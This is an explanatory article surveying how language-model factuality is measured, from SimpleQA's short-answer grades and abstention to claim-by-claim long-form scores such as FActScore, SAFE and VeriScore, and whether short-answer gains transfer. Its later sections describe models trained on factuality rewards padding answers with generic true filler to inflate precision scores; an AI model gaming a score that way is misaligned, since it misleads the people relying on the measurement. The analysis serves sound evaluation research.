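# Do Gains in Short-Answer Factual Accuracy Carry Over to Long Answers, Agent Tasks and Advice?

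## Short answers, long answers and agent tasks: what transfer would mean

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Its factuality is the degree to which the statements it presents as fact are true. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement presented as fact a hallucination. Developers often measure factuality with short questions that have one right answer, since software can mark those easily, and scores on such questions have risen steeply since 2024. But people also often use these models for explanations that run to several paragraphs, research reports and advice, where a gain on short questions may not appear. When it does, researchers call this transfer or generalisation.

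The same fact can come up in a short answer, a long answer or an agent task. For example, Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. If a user asks who received the award that year, the reply is a name, and marking it takes one comparison. If the user asks for a biography of Sugeno, the award is one sentence among perhaps forty. The model may omit it, and any mistakes about his birthplace or employers appear in the same text. The user can also ask for a report on everyone who has won the award from an agent, meaning a model that pursues a task over many steps and calls tools such as a search engine. The agent has to find a list of winners, read it correctly, keep each name with its year while drafting, and cite the right page. It can get the 2010 winner right even if it learned nothing about Sugeno in training. It can also copy the name from the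 line above and get the winner wrong, even if it would have answered the short question correctly.

Short-form factuality is how often a model answers correctly when a question has one brief, checkable answer. Long-form factuality is how accurate and complete the claims are in an answer of a paragraph or more. Graders usually split such an answer into single claims and check each one.

### SimpleQA and its three grades

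The Sugeno question comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that OpenAI released in October 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how paid trainers wrote the 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so a trainer had to ask "which city" if "where" would have allowed several answers. A second trainer then answered without seeing the first one's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. After checking a further 1,000 questions, the team estimated the remaining error rate at about 3%.

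The trainers also collected the questions adversarially, keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. This selection partly accounts for low scores on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly in 2024, but that figure is not an estimate of how often it erred on the questions people ordinarily asked.

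A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know." Declining to answer in this way is called abstention.

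With *C*, *I* and *N* for the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted replies, the two basic scores are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+I+N},\qquad \text{accuracy over attempted questions}=\frac{C}{C+I}.$$

The headline number is often their harmonic mean, the F-score:

$$F=\frac{2C}{2C+2I+N}.$$

Some invented numbers show what these can hide. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and two different training runs produce two successors.

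| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy over attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 700 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| More cautious | 300 | 300 | 400 | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Better informed | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The cautious successor gives no more right answers than the original. It has become better at telling which of its guesses are bad, which is worth having, but anyone who sees only the 50% could easily take it for the most knowledgeable of the three. (Real caution is clumsier than this and usually costs some correct answers too.)

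Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, applied a published training method called FLAME to a small open model and tested it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Accuracy over attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but accuracy over all questions went from 3.4% to 3.2%. The first figure rose because the trained model declined more often. It got 32 right out of 149 attempts, while the original got 34 right out of 188.

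Another problem with comparing two models by accuracy over attempted questions is that each model is scored on a different set of questions, depending on when it abstains. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) points out that methods that abstain more answer fewer and easier questions.

The F-score often rewards guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. From the formula, one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains by giving any answer that has a better than 15% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty, with one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus *p* for a wrong one. At *p* = 9, answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. Someone still has to choose *p*, and the right value depends on the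 use, such as a pub quiz or a drug dose.

Each of these scores covers one piece of information per reply. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the grading instructions to tell the grader to ignore everything in a reply beyond the direct answer. That is sensible for measuring recall, but a correct name followed by three false sentences still earns full marks, and in a biography the sentences around any one fact make up most of the answer. Replies that decline to answer can also contain errors. For *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on things that do not exist, researchers read 64 replies in which models had declined to describe the invented item and found false or made-up content elsewhere in 17.2% of them.

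### Where short-form scores stand

*SimpleQA Verified* is Google's cleaned version of SimpleQA, cut to 1,000 questions. The original had some wrong reference answers and repetitive questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on the cleaned set rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. As of late 2026, the best models also do well on newer questions. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 79% of the questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers law, health, software and other professional fields.

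Knowledge and caution have not risen together. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also publishes a hallucination rate. This is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to get a question right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. An earlier Claude, Fable 5, ranked first for recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. Developers' models differ widely in how often they decline. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that the Jais models set to think at length decline to answer more than 80% of the English SimpleQA Verified questions they do not get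 right, compared with under 2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even the wording of the prompt can change these numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Two accuracy figures labelled SimpleQA Verified may therefore come from quite different tests, and a gain from one to the other could reflect new knowledge, more willingness to guess, or an added instruction.

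### From memory, or from documents

The scores above are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so they restrict the benchmark to models without them. Scores are also getting high on harder tests of searching. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose short answers a model must find on the web, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 90.4% of them right in the *Jais 3* evaluations.

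Grounded answering is another separate skill, since the model must write from documents it is given. *Thomson* (2026), another technical report on model training, tests this with FACTS Grounding, which has 860 prompts and source material of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short book. Judges check whether a long response stays within the supplied text. A model could therefore do well with almost no relevant knowledge of its own, or fail despite being well informed because it added information from its training.

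One system can perform differently on each of these. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 on closed-book questions, 83.8 on questions with search and 69.0 on grounded writing. The question sets differ, so the gaps between the scores mean little, but no single score measures how factual Gemini 3 Pro is overall. The remedies differ too. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) observe in *HalluLens* that abstention prevents false content without adding knowledge, whereas retrieving documents does add it.

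An agent's research report differs from a SimpleQA answer both in length and in where the facts come from. If a model does well on SimpleQA and badly on the report, the gap may not be due to length.

### Three things "transfer" can mean

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleQA covers only a narrow setting, and they leave two questions open. The first, near the start of their paper, is whether *improved* behaviour on short questions generalises to long-form factuality. The second, at the end, is whether the ability to give factual short answers *correlates* with the ability to write long factual ones, which they say "remains an open research question". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) repeats the second wording.

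Same-fact agreement is the narrowest sense of transfer. It holds when a fact that a model gets right in a short answer is also right in its long answer. To test it, an experimenter asks the same model about the same facts twice, once in separate questions and once in a request for a longer text, and compares the results fact by fact. Because the model and the facts are the same, a mismatch suggests an effect of the format or the ordinary randomness of sampling an answer twice. The experimenter also needs a rule for omissions, since a biography that never mentions the Rosenblatt Award is neither right nor wrong about it.

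Cross-model correlation means that models with higher scores on short questions also have higher scores on long tasks. Testing for it requires running many models on both kinds of task. *HalluLens* includes short questions and requests for long answers, both drawn from Wikipedia, as well as questions about invented entities that a model should decline to answer. Bang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it departs from the training data or the prompt, so an outdated answer learned faithfully from the training data does not qualify. But a strong correlation could arise simply because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

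Training transfer is causal: it means that training that raises short-form scores also raises scores on long or agent tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model prompts with good answers and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the answers, including their format and length, and it also learns from them whether to decline questions.

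In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The Jais team, for instance, sampled 16 responses to each prompt and compared each one's reward with the group average. The scoring rule determines what the model learns about guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues studied, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right then scores 3*q* − 1 on average, which is better than declining only when *q* is above two thirds.

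The natural way to study training transfer is to run both kinds of test on one model before and after training it. Amatya and colleagues did this with five published methods on a single base model, using two short-answer tests and two long-answer ones. This design can show that the training caused a change, but only for that model and that recipe, and it can test transfer only if short-answer accuracy really improves. It also does not by itself show how the training caused the change. The reinforcement learning stage in *Jais 3* contained no agent tasks, yet 34 of the 41 agent scores that the team could compare went up. The team suggests, but did not test, that this was partly because the models got stuck in repetitive loops less often, which can raise an agent's scores without improving its factual knowledge.

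Transfer can hold in one of the three senses and fail in another. Imagine 100 facts, each tested once as a direct question and once as part of a long answer. Model A gets 40 right in each format, model B 60 and model C 80, so the correlation across models is perfect. But the 40 facts A gets right in one format might not overlap at all with the 40 it gets right in the other. Even C could fail, in its long answers, on 20 of the 80 facts it gets right when asked directly.

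The cautious model in the table is another example. Suppose all 300 facts it gets right alone also come out right in its biographies, both before and after training, so that same-fact agreement is complete. If the model has learned only to decline direct questions, it will keep writing the same false sentences in those biographies. Its accuracy over attempted questions rises from 30% to 50%, but its long answers are as unreliable as before.

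Training transfer can also hold when short and long scores don't correlate across models. A training recipe might add five points to any model's score on both tasks. But models from different developers differ in how readily they decline to answer. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had nearly the same accuracy on the questions they attempted (54.1% and 53.8%), but their accuracy over all questions was 19.2% and 50.9%, because Opus 4 attempted only about a third of them. If the models that decline most on short questions also write the most careful long answers, the ranking by accuracy over all short questions could be the reverse of the ranking on the long task, even though the recipe would improve every model.

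## How long answers are scored claim by claim

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a single sentence in a biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong employer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some pieces were supported and others were not.

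They therefore scored claims, which are short statements of one piece of information each, instead of sentences. Most later methods follow the same plan. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops any that can't be checked. Software then retrieves evidence for each remaining claim, and a model labels the claim as supported or not. The last step combines the labels into a score.

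### Splitting up a biography

The first three steps involve choices that change the score. Take this biography of an invented chemist:

> Ilse Brandvik was a Norwegian chemist, among the finest of her generation. She studied in Oslo, where she met the botanist Per Holm. The war closed her laboratory. She then moved to Bergen, and in 1953 she founded the city's first institute for marine chemistry.

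Here are two reasonable ways to split it.

| Sentence | Smallest pieces | One event or state per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brandvik was Norwegian. Brandvik was a chemist. | Brandvik was a Norwegian chemist. |
| 2 | Brandvik studied in Oslo. Brandvik met Per Holm in Oslo. Per Holm was a botanist. | Brandvik studied in Oslo. Brandvik met the botanist Per Holm in Oslo. |
| 3 | The war closed Brandvik's laboratory. Brandvik moved to Bergen. Brandvik founded an institute for marine chemistry in Bergen. Brandvik founded her Bergen institute in 1953. Brandvik's institute was Bergen's first for marine chemistry. | Brandvik moved to Bergen after the war closed her laboratory. Brandvik founded Bergen's first institute for marine chemistry in 1953. |

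Both lists leave out "among the finest of her generation" because no evidence would settle it. They replace "she" and "the city" with names, since the checker will see each claim alone, but they leave "the war" unchanged. A reader would guess from the date that this was the Second World War, but the text doesn't specify it, and a model that fills in the name could add a mistake.

If the founding date is wrong and everything else is right, the left-hand list has nine supported claims out of ten (90%) and the right-hand list has four out of five (80%). Now suppose the date is right, but Brandvik actually moved to Bergen before the war closed her laboratory, not after. All ten claims in the left-hand list are true, so the biography gets a perfect score on that list despite the error. The error lowers the score only on the right-hand list, which includes a claim about the order of events.

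### From Wikipedia to web search

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements, and because Wikipedia covers people well. They asked three systems to write about 183 people. The model InstructGPT split each biography into separate claims, freelancers corrected the splits, and other freelancers checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all the biographies the system wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

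"Supported" means backed by Wikipedia, which is not quite the same as true. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so a claim about Brandvik's nationality counts as much as one about the institute she founded.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built automatic versions. The best ones retrieve passages from Wikipedia and use a language model to label each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version came within two percentage points of the human score, although no single version was best for all three.

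ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than claims near the start. Min and colleagues infer that testing with short questions alone may be inadequate, because it would not catch errors that arise late in an answer. They suggest that early mistakes may lead to later ones, or that biographies may begin with the best-known facts. If the order of the facts is the main reason, systems would answer short questions about the later facts wrongly as often as they get those facts wrong in a biography, and the length of the answer would not be the cause.

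In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies. They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their scoring program, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches Google for evidence. In *FactAlign* (2024), a training study that followed SAFE's procedure, each prompt ends with a request for as many details and examples as possible, so the test measures models on deliberately detailed answers.

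Checking claims by web search meant rewriting them first. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) explain in *VERISCORE* that FActScore could leave "his notable film credits include The Game" unchanged because it checked every claim against the Wikipedia article on one known person. As a Google query, the same words don't identify anyone. SAFE therefore calls a language model once per claim to replace vague references, and again to decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. The second call is unreliable. When Song and colleagues ran it on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them, and more than half of the claims it removed were relevant.

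They also found that SAFE splits sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it produced four separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Easy claims like the first inflate the score, and near-duplicates cause one fact to be counted several times.

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes one event or state with the details that identify it, much like those in the right-hand column above. The extracting model receives the question, along with up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements.

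VeriScore checks each claim against the titles and short snippets of up to ten Google results. It treats a claim as unsupported if the results contradict it or are inconclusive. When people checked 320 claims against such results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 3% contradicted. A low score may therefore mean that a model invented things, or that it wrote about topics that search snippets rarely cover. *FactBench* (2024) has a separate "undecidable" label for claims that the evidence cannot settle, but its hallucination score still penalises them.

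### Combining the labels

If a checker examines *T* claims in an answer and finds *S* of them supported, factual precision is

$$P=\frac{S}{T}.$$

On its own, this rewards brevity, because the easiest way to make no mistakes is to state a few well-known facts and stop. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she became queen. FActScore also ignores refusals, so a model can raise its average by declining to write about obscure people. ChatGPT declined 14% of the time and InstructGPT less than 1%.

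Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore added a form of recall, meaning how much of what an answer should contain it does contain. They fix a number *K* of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$R=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If no claim has support, the score is zero. Here are three imaginary answers to the same question, scored with two values of *K*.

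| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall, *K* = 20 | F1@20 | Recall, *K* = 40 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Detailed | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Very long | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The brief answer scores lowest even though it contains no errors. At *K* = 20 the detailed and very long answers tie, although the detailed one contains 5 unsupported claims and the very long one contains 20. Raising *K* to 40 lowers the score of the same detailed answer to 0.62.

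F1@K can also reward guessing. While *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), which has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score. The same threshold therefore applies, and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, only precision affects the score, so an extra claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision.

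Researchers choose *K* in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims per answer in each domain, which ranges from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. Bang and colleagues cite LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. There, Claude 3 Haiku has the highest precision, 92.8%, but scores only 73.5 at *K* = 64. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 on VeriScore, compared with 56.0 for the June version. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

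Precision and F1@K don't measure whether the claims answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used such scores as training rewards in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They saw a model answer "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

All these scores are based on individual claims and give partial credit. Response-level accuracy is stricter, since it counts an answer as correct only if every claim in it is correct. Min and colleagues compare two biographies with precision of 66.7% and 10%, and both would score zero under the stricter measure. The two measures are the same for an answer with one claim, but the gap between them grows quickly as answers get longer. If each of 25 claims has an independent 90% chance of being right, only 7% of answers are free of errors. At 95% per claim, 28% are.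 Real errors tend to cluster, which would make both shares higher. A study that compared short-answer accuracy with response-level accuracy would therefore find a steep drop in long answers even if the model were just as accurate on each claim.

### Faster and more careful checking

VeriScore is slow. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims. Scoring it takes 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to the model that checks claims, or about 100 seconds in all. The paper's replacement, VeriFastScore, uses each sentence of the answer, unchanged, as a search query. It then gives the whole answer and all the search snippets to one small model, which lists and labels the claims in a single pass.

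VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Their scores correlate at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models, so VeriFastScore is better suited to ranking models than to judging one reply. But its developers trained it on VeriScore's output, so these correlations measure how well it imitates VeriScore, including VeriScore's mistakes. The VeriFastScore paper also defines recall using all the claims in an answer, where VeriScore uses only the supported ones. With *K* = 20, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 therefore scores 0.67 instead of 0.50, although both measures are called F1@K.

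*FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves time by searching less. Its extracting model reads many sentences at once, which reduces duplicate claims, and immediately gives a verdict on each claim. If the verdict is definite and has a high enough probability, the pipeline accepts it without a search, so the only evidence for it is the model's own memory. For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, whereas earlier methods relied on snippets of about 24 words.

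The team tested this on 400 answers split and labelled by hand. The human labels gave an average score of 0.792, compared with 0.780 from FaStFact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStFact's close match is partly luck, because it scored biographies too high (0.677 against the human figure of 0.522) and the other four kinds of answer too low, so the errors partly cancelled.

Wan and colleagues also replace *K*. They object that F1@K never penalises padding, and that researchers usually derive *K* from the output of the same software they are testing. Their version uses *K′*, the number of claims that people found in the particular answer, and lowers recall when the number of supported claims is above or below it:

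$$R_{K'}=\frac{2}{1+e^{\gamma\,|S-K'|}},$$

where γ sets how steep the penalty is. This penalises software that extracts too many claims. But it no longer measures whether an answer is complete, because *K′* comes from the answer itself. The brief answer in the table, with four claims and all four supported, would get full marks.

Other work tries to keep more of the original meaning. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 13% of 451 claims extracted by SAFE were incomplete, most often because SAFE had dropped a condition. For example, one answer stated that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE extracted the fall but left out the condition. SAFE also missed about one link between events per answer, such as a cause or an order in time, as in the second Brandvik example. VeriFact uses three language models to look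 for both faults, and a model then rewrites the incomplete claims and adds the missing ones. When people completed such claims by hand, about a quarter of them changed label, mostly from supported to something worse, so a score based on the incomplete versions would have been too high.

*FactReasoner* (2025) still splits an answer into separate claims but evaluates them together, using a probabilistic model of how the claims and evidence support or contradict one another.

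*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. It finds pairs of entities that a sentence links, such as Brandvik and Bergen, and joins them into a graph. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model checks the pairs one at a time, with the full sentence as context, and searches again for any it cannot settle. This takes about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

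On 2,468 sentences that all three methods had judged, ElementCheck distinguished supported, refuted and undecided sentences better than VeriScore and FaStFact did. Its accuracy, averaged over the three labels, was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore and 48% for FaStFact. With only two labels, supported and not supported, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74%. ElementCheck also counts a whole sentence as wrong if one detail is wrong. With the wrong founding date, two of Brandvik's three sentences pass, so the score is 67%, compared with 80% and 90% from the two lists of claims.

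### Recall against a list of facts

A fixed *K* requires as many claims for a simple question as for a complicated one, and any supported claims count. Liu and colleagues instead listed the facts an answer might be expected to contain. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the reference facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, four leading models of the time wrote answers, and VeriFact kept the supported claims as reference facts. Recall is the share of reference facts that appear in the new answer.

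Measuring recall catches answers that are accurate but useless. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level. Every claim in the reply was supported, but recall was 34% because the reply gave none of the reasons.

Recall depends heavily on the list used to measure it. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the prompts with model-written lists and 17% on the Reddit prompts, while its precision was similar on both (85% and 81%). Part of the gap arises because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the model-written lists. Human answers also vary more, so a single reply is unlikely to cover most of what several people thought worth mentioning. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o left out 83% of what a reader needed.

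### The questions themselves

GPT-4 wrote the LongFact prompts without human review, and some of them are faulty. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found one about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. Another is about a person too obscure for anyone to check the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues also estimate that 16% of the hard prompts in *FactBench* are requests for opinions, such as which countries are strongest in a video game. Answers to these prompts score badly whatever the model knows, because evidence to check them against is lacking.

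FACTORY contains 10,156 questions. Language models wrote the initial set from Wikipedia titles, and questions that Llama models answered with precision of 60% or more were discarded. Then 39 people corrected or rejected the rest. A typical question asks about Benni McCarthy's difficulties in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and the team's results in league and cup. On a "hard" subset of 421 questions, Claude and GPT models reached only about 50% precision.

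The team then gave six leading models of early 2025 the prompts along with retrieved passages, and people checked 100 sentences from each model on each set, spending about 12 minutes per sentence. Precision was around 90% on LongFact, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on the hard subset. As with SimpleQA, the low scores partly result from choosing questions that models had failed. The unsupported 40% on the hard subset includes claims for which the checkers found no evidence either way.

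Chen and colleagues also tested why the hard prompts are hard, this time without retrieved passages. They broke 100 of these prompts into roughly two general questions each, about the people and things named in them, and gave the questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Precision rose but stayed below the usual level on older benchmarks, so the models evidently lacked some of the basic knowledge. The team attributes the rest of the difficulty to reasoning across several facts. But the original prompts also ask for more obscure details than the general questions do, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of obscurity.

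## How far claim-by-claim scores can be trusted

If a model's short answers become more accurate while its long-form score stays the same, either the gain did not carry over or the long-form score did not detect it. A long-form score can also rise when the answers are no more accurate than before.

Amatya and colleagues measured how large such errors can be. While comparing five training methods, they scored the same long answers several times, changing one part of the scoring procedure each time.

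| Change in the scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Count only claims relevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the order of the models changes |
| Raise *K* from 5 to 29 for biographies | The untrained model's F1@K falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
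| Leave out answers that contain no claims, instead of giving them zero | One model's precision on general instructions rises from 10% to 78% |
| Run the scoring twice | Fewer than half of the answers get identical lists of claims |

In the first two rows, which cover models that gave long answers, switching the evidence source changed precision more than any training method did.

### Filler, evidence and *K*

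When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Almost all the claims in this answer had support, so it earned 0.93 out of 1 on the accuracy part of the model's training reward. VeriScore also counted some near-duplicate claims twice, as SAFE does.

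Removing irrelevant claims can change which model looks best. The model trained with the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, had the highest precision on general instructions before filtering, at 62.4%. Filtering lowered this to 47.1%, level with the lowest of the models that answered at length. But the language model that did the filtering was too strict. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The answers therefore contained fewer irrelevant claims than the drop in precision suggests.

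A model can also produce filler on purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, asked ChatGPT for something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. It wrote that he was a professional football player, was part of a football squad and was a player in a football league. Models trained to write like this can exceed 80% precision without showing any substantial knowledge. CORE therefore selects a subset of the claims before checking them. No claim in the subset may imply another, and each claim *c* has a weight that depends on how surprising it is:

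$$w(c)=\min_{h}\bigl(-\log P(c\mid h)\bigr),$$

where *h* ranges over statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "Adil Rami is a person." A claim that follows from one of these has a weight near zero.

Whether training appears to improve factual precision can also depend on the source used to check claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. This difference did not affect all models equally. FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the untrained model when claims were checked with web search, but significantly higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia.

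The choice of *K* affected the ranking less. On biographies, the models stayed in the same order at every value from 5 to 29. However, when *K* is the median claim count, as in VeriScore, adding one model to the comparison can change the scores of all the others. When Amatya and colleagues added a second FactGRPO run, the median for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain in F1@K was no longer significant.

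Short-answer scores have a similar weakness, because a language model usually grades them. The team regraded answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a different judge. Up to a third of the labels changed, and the untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. So when a gain on a short-answer test seems not to carry over to other tasks, the gain itself may have been unreliable.

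### The size of a claim

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took 12 models' biographies of 500 people and split them into claims using each of six methods. FActScore changed with the method, as did the number of claims faithful to the original text, which ranged from 20 to 42 per biography.

Some of the difference came from mistakes in splitting sentences into claims. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil." The original sentences supported only 86% of this method's claims, yet FActScore would count any of the other 14% as errors in the biography if Wikipedia did not support them. Wanner and colleagues recommend first checking each claim against its original sentence and discarding it if the sentence does not support it.

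Even when an answer is split into claims perfectly, a wrong date lowers the score more if the claims are large, as in the two lists about Ilse Brandvik. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids this by giving credit for each part of a claim separately. In one of its examples, the core statement is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments.

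Large claims can also raise a score. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker sometimes accepted a complex claim when the evidence supported only part of it. But splitting claims into smaller ones doesn't reliably make checking more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four parts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy as a checker. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that the effect of splitting depends on the evidence. Splitting raised the checker's F1 by 0.06 on one dataset, where each part came with its own evidence, and lowered it by 0.07 on another, where the parts did not have their own evidence.

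Claim-by-claim scores are harder to use as a measure of transfer when training changes a model's style. If the model starts putting more dates and places into each sentence, VeriScore may extract claims that each contain more details, and the score can fall even though the same share of the details is right.

### True claims that mislead together

The Brandvik biography was false because it put two events in the wrong order, although each of its smallest claims was true. Mixing up two people can have the same effect. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. One Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. FActScore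 was 100% because Wikipedia supports both claims.

Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against one person's article. In human-annotated biographies, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open models. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The names were chosen to cause confusion and the models are now old, so these figures show how much FActScore can miss, but not how often current models mix people up.

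In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) deliberately produced misleading texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model split each summary into events, shuffled the events and had the model retell them in the new order. In one example, a man's violence came before a breakup, but the shuffled version implies that the woman provoked the violence by going out with someone else.

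They then measured how often a scoring method rated a true summary above a shuffled one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini did so 64.2% of the time when it read the source and the whole summary without splitting the summary into claims. FActScore used the same model to check its claims, so the splitting appears to have lowered its result by about 14 points. GPT-4o mini is weak by 2026 standards, but a stronger checker would not help FActScore here, because splitting removes the order of events before checking starts.

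*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that readers infer more than a text states, so even a logically sound claim can mislead.

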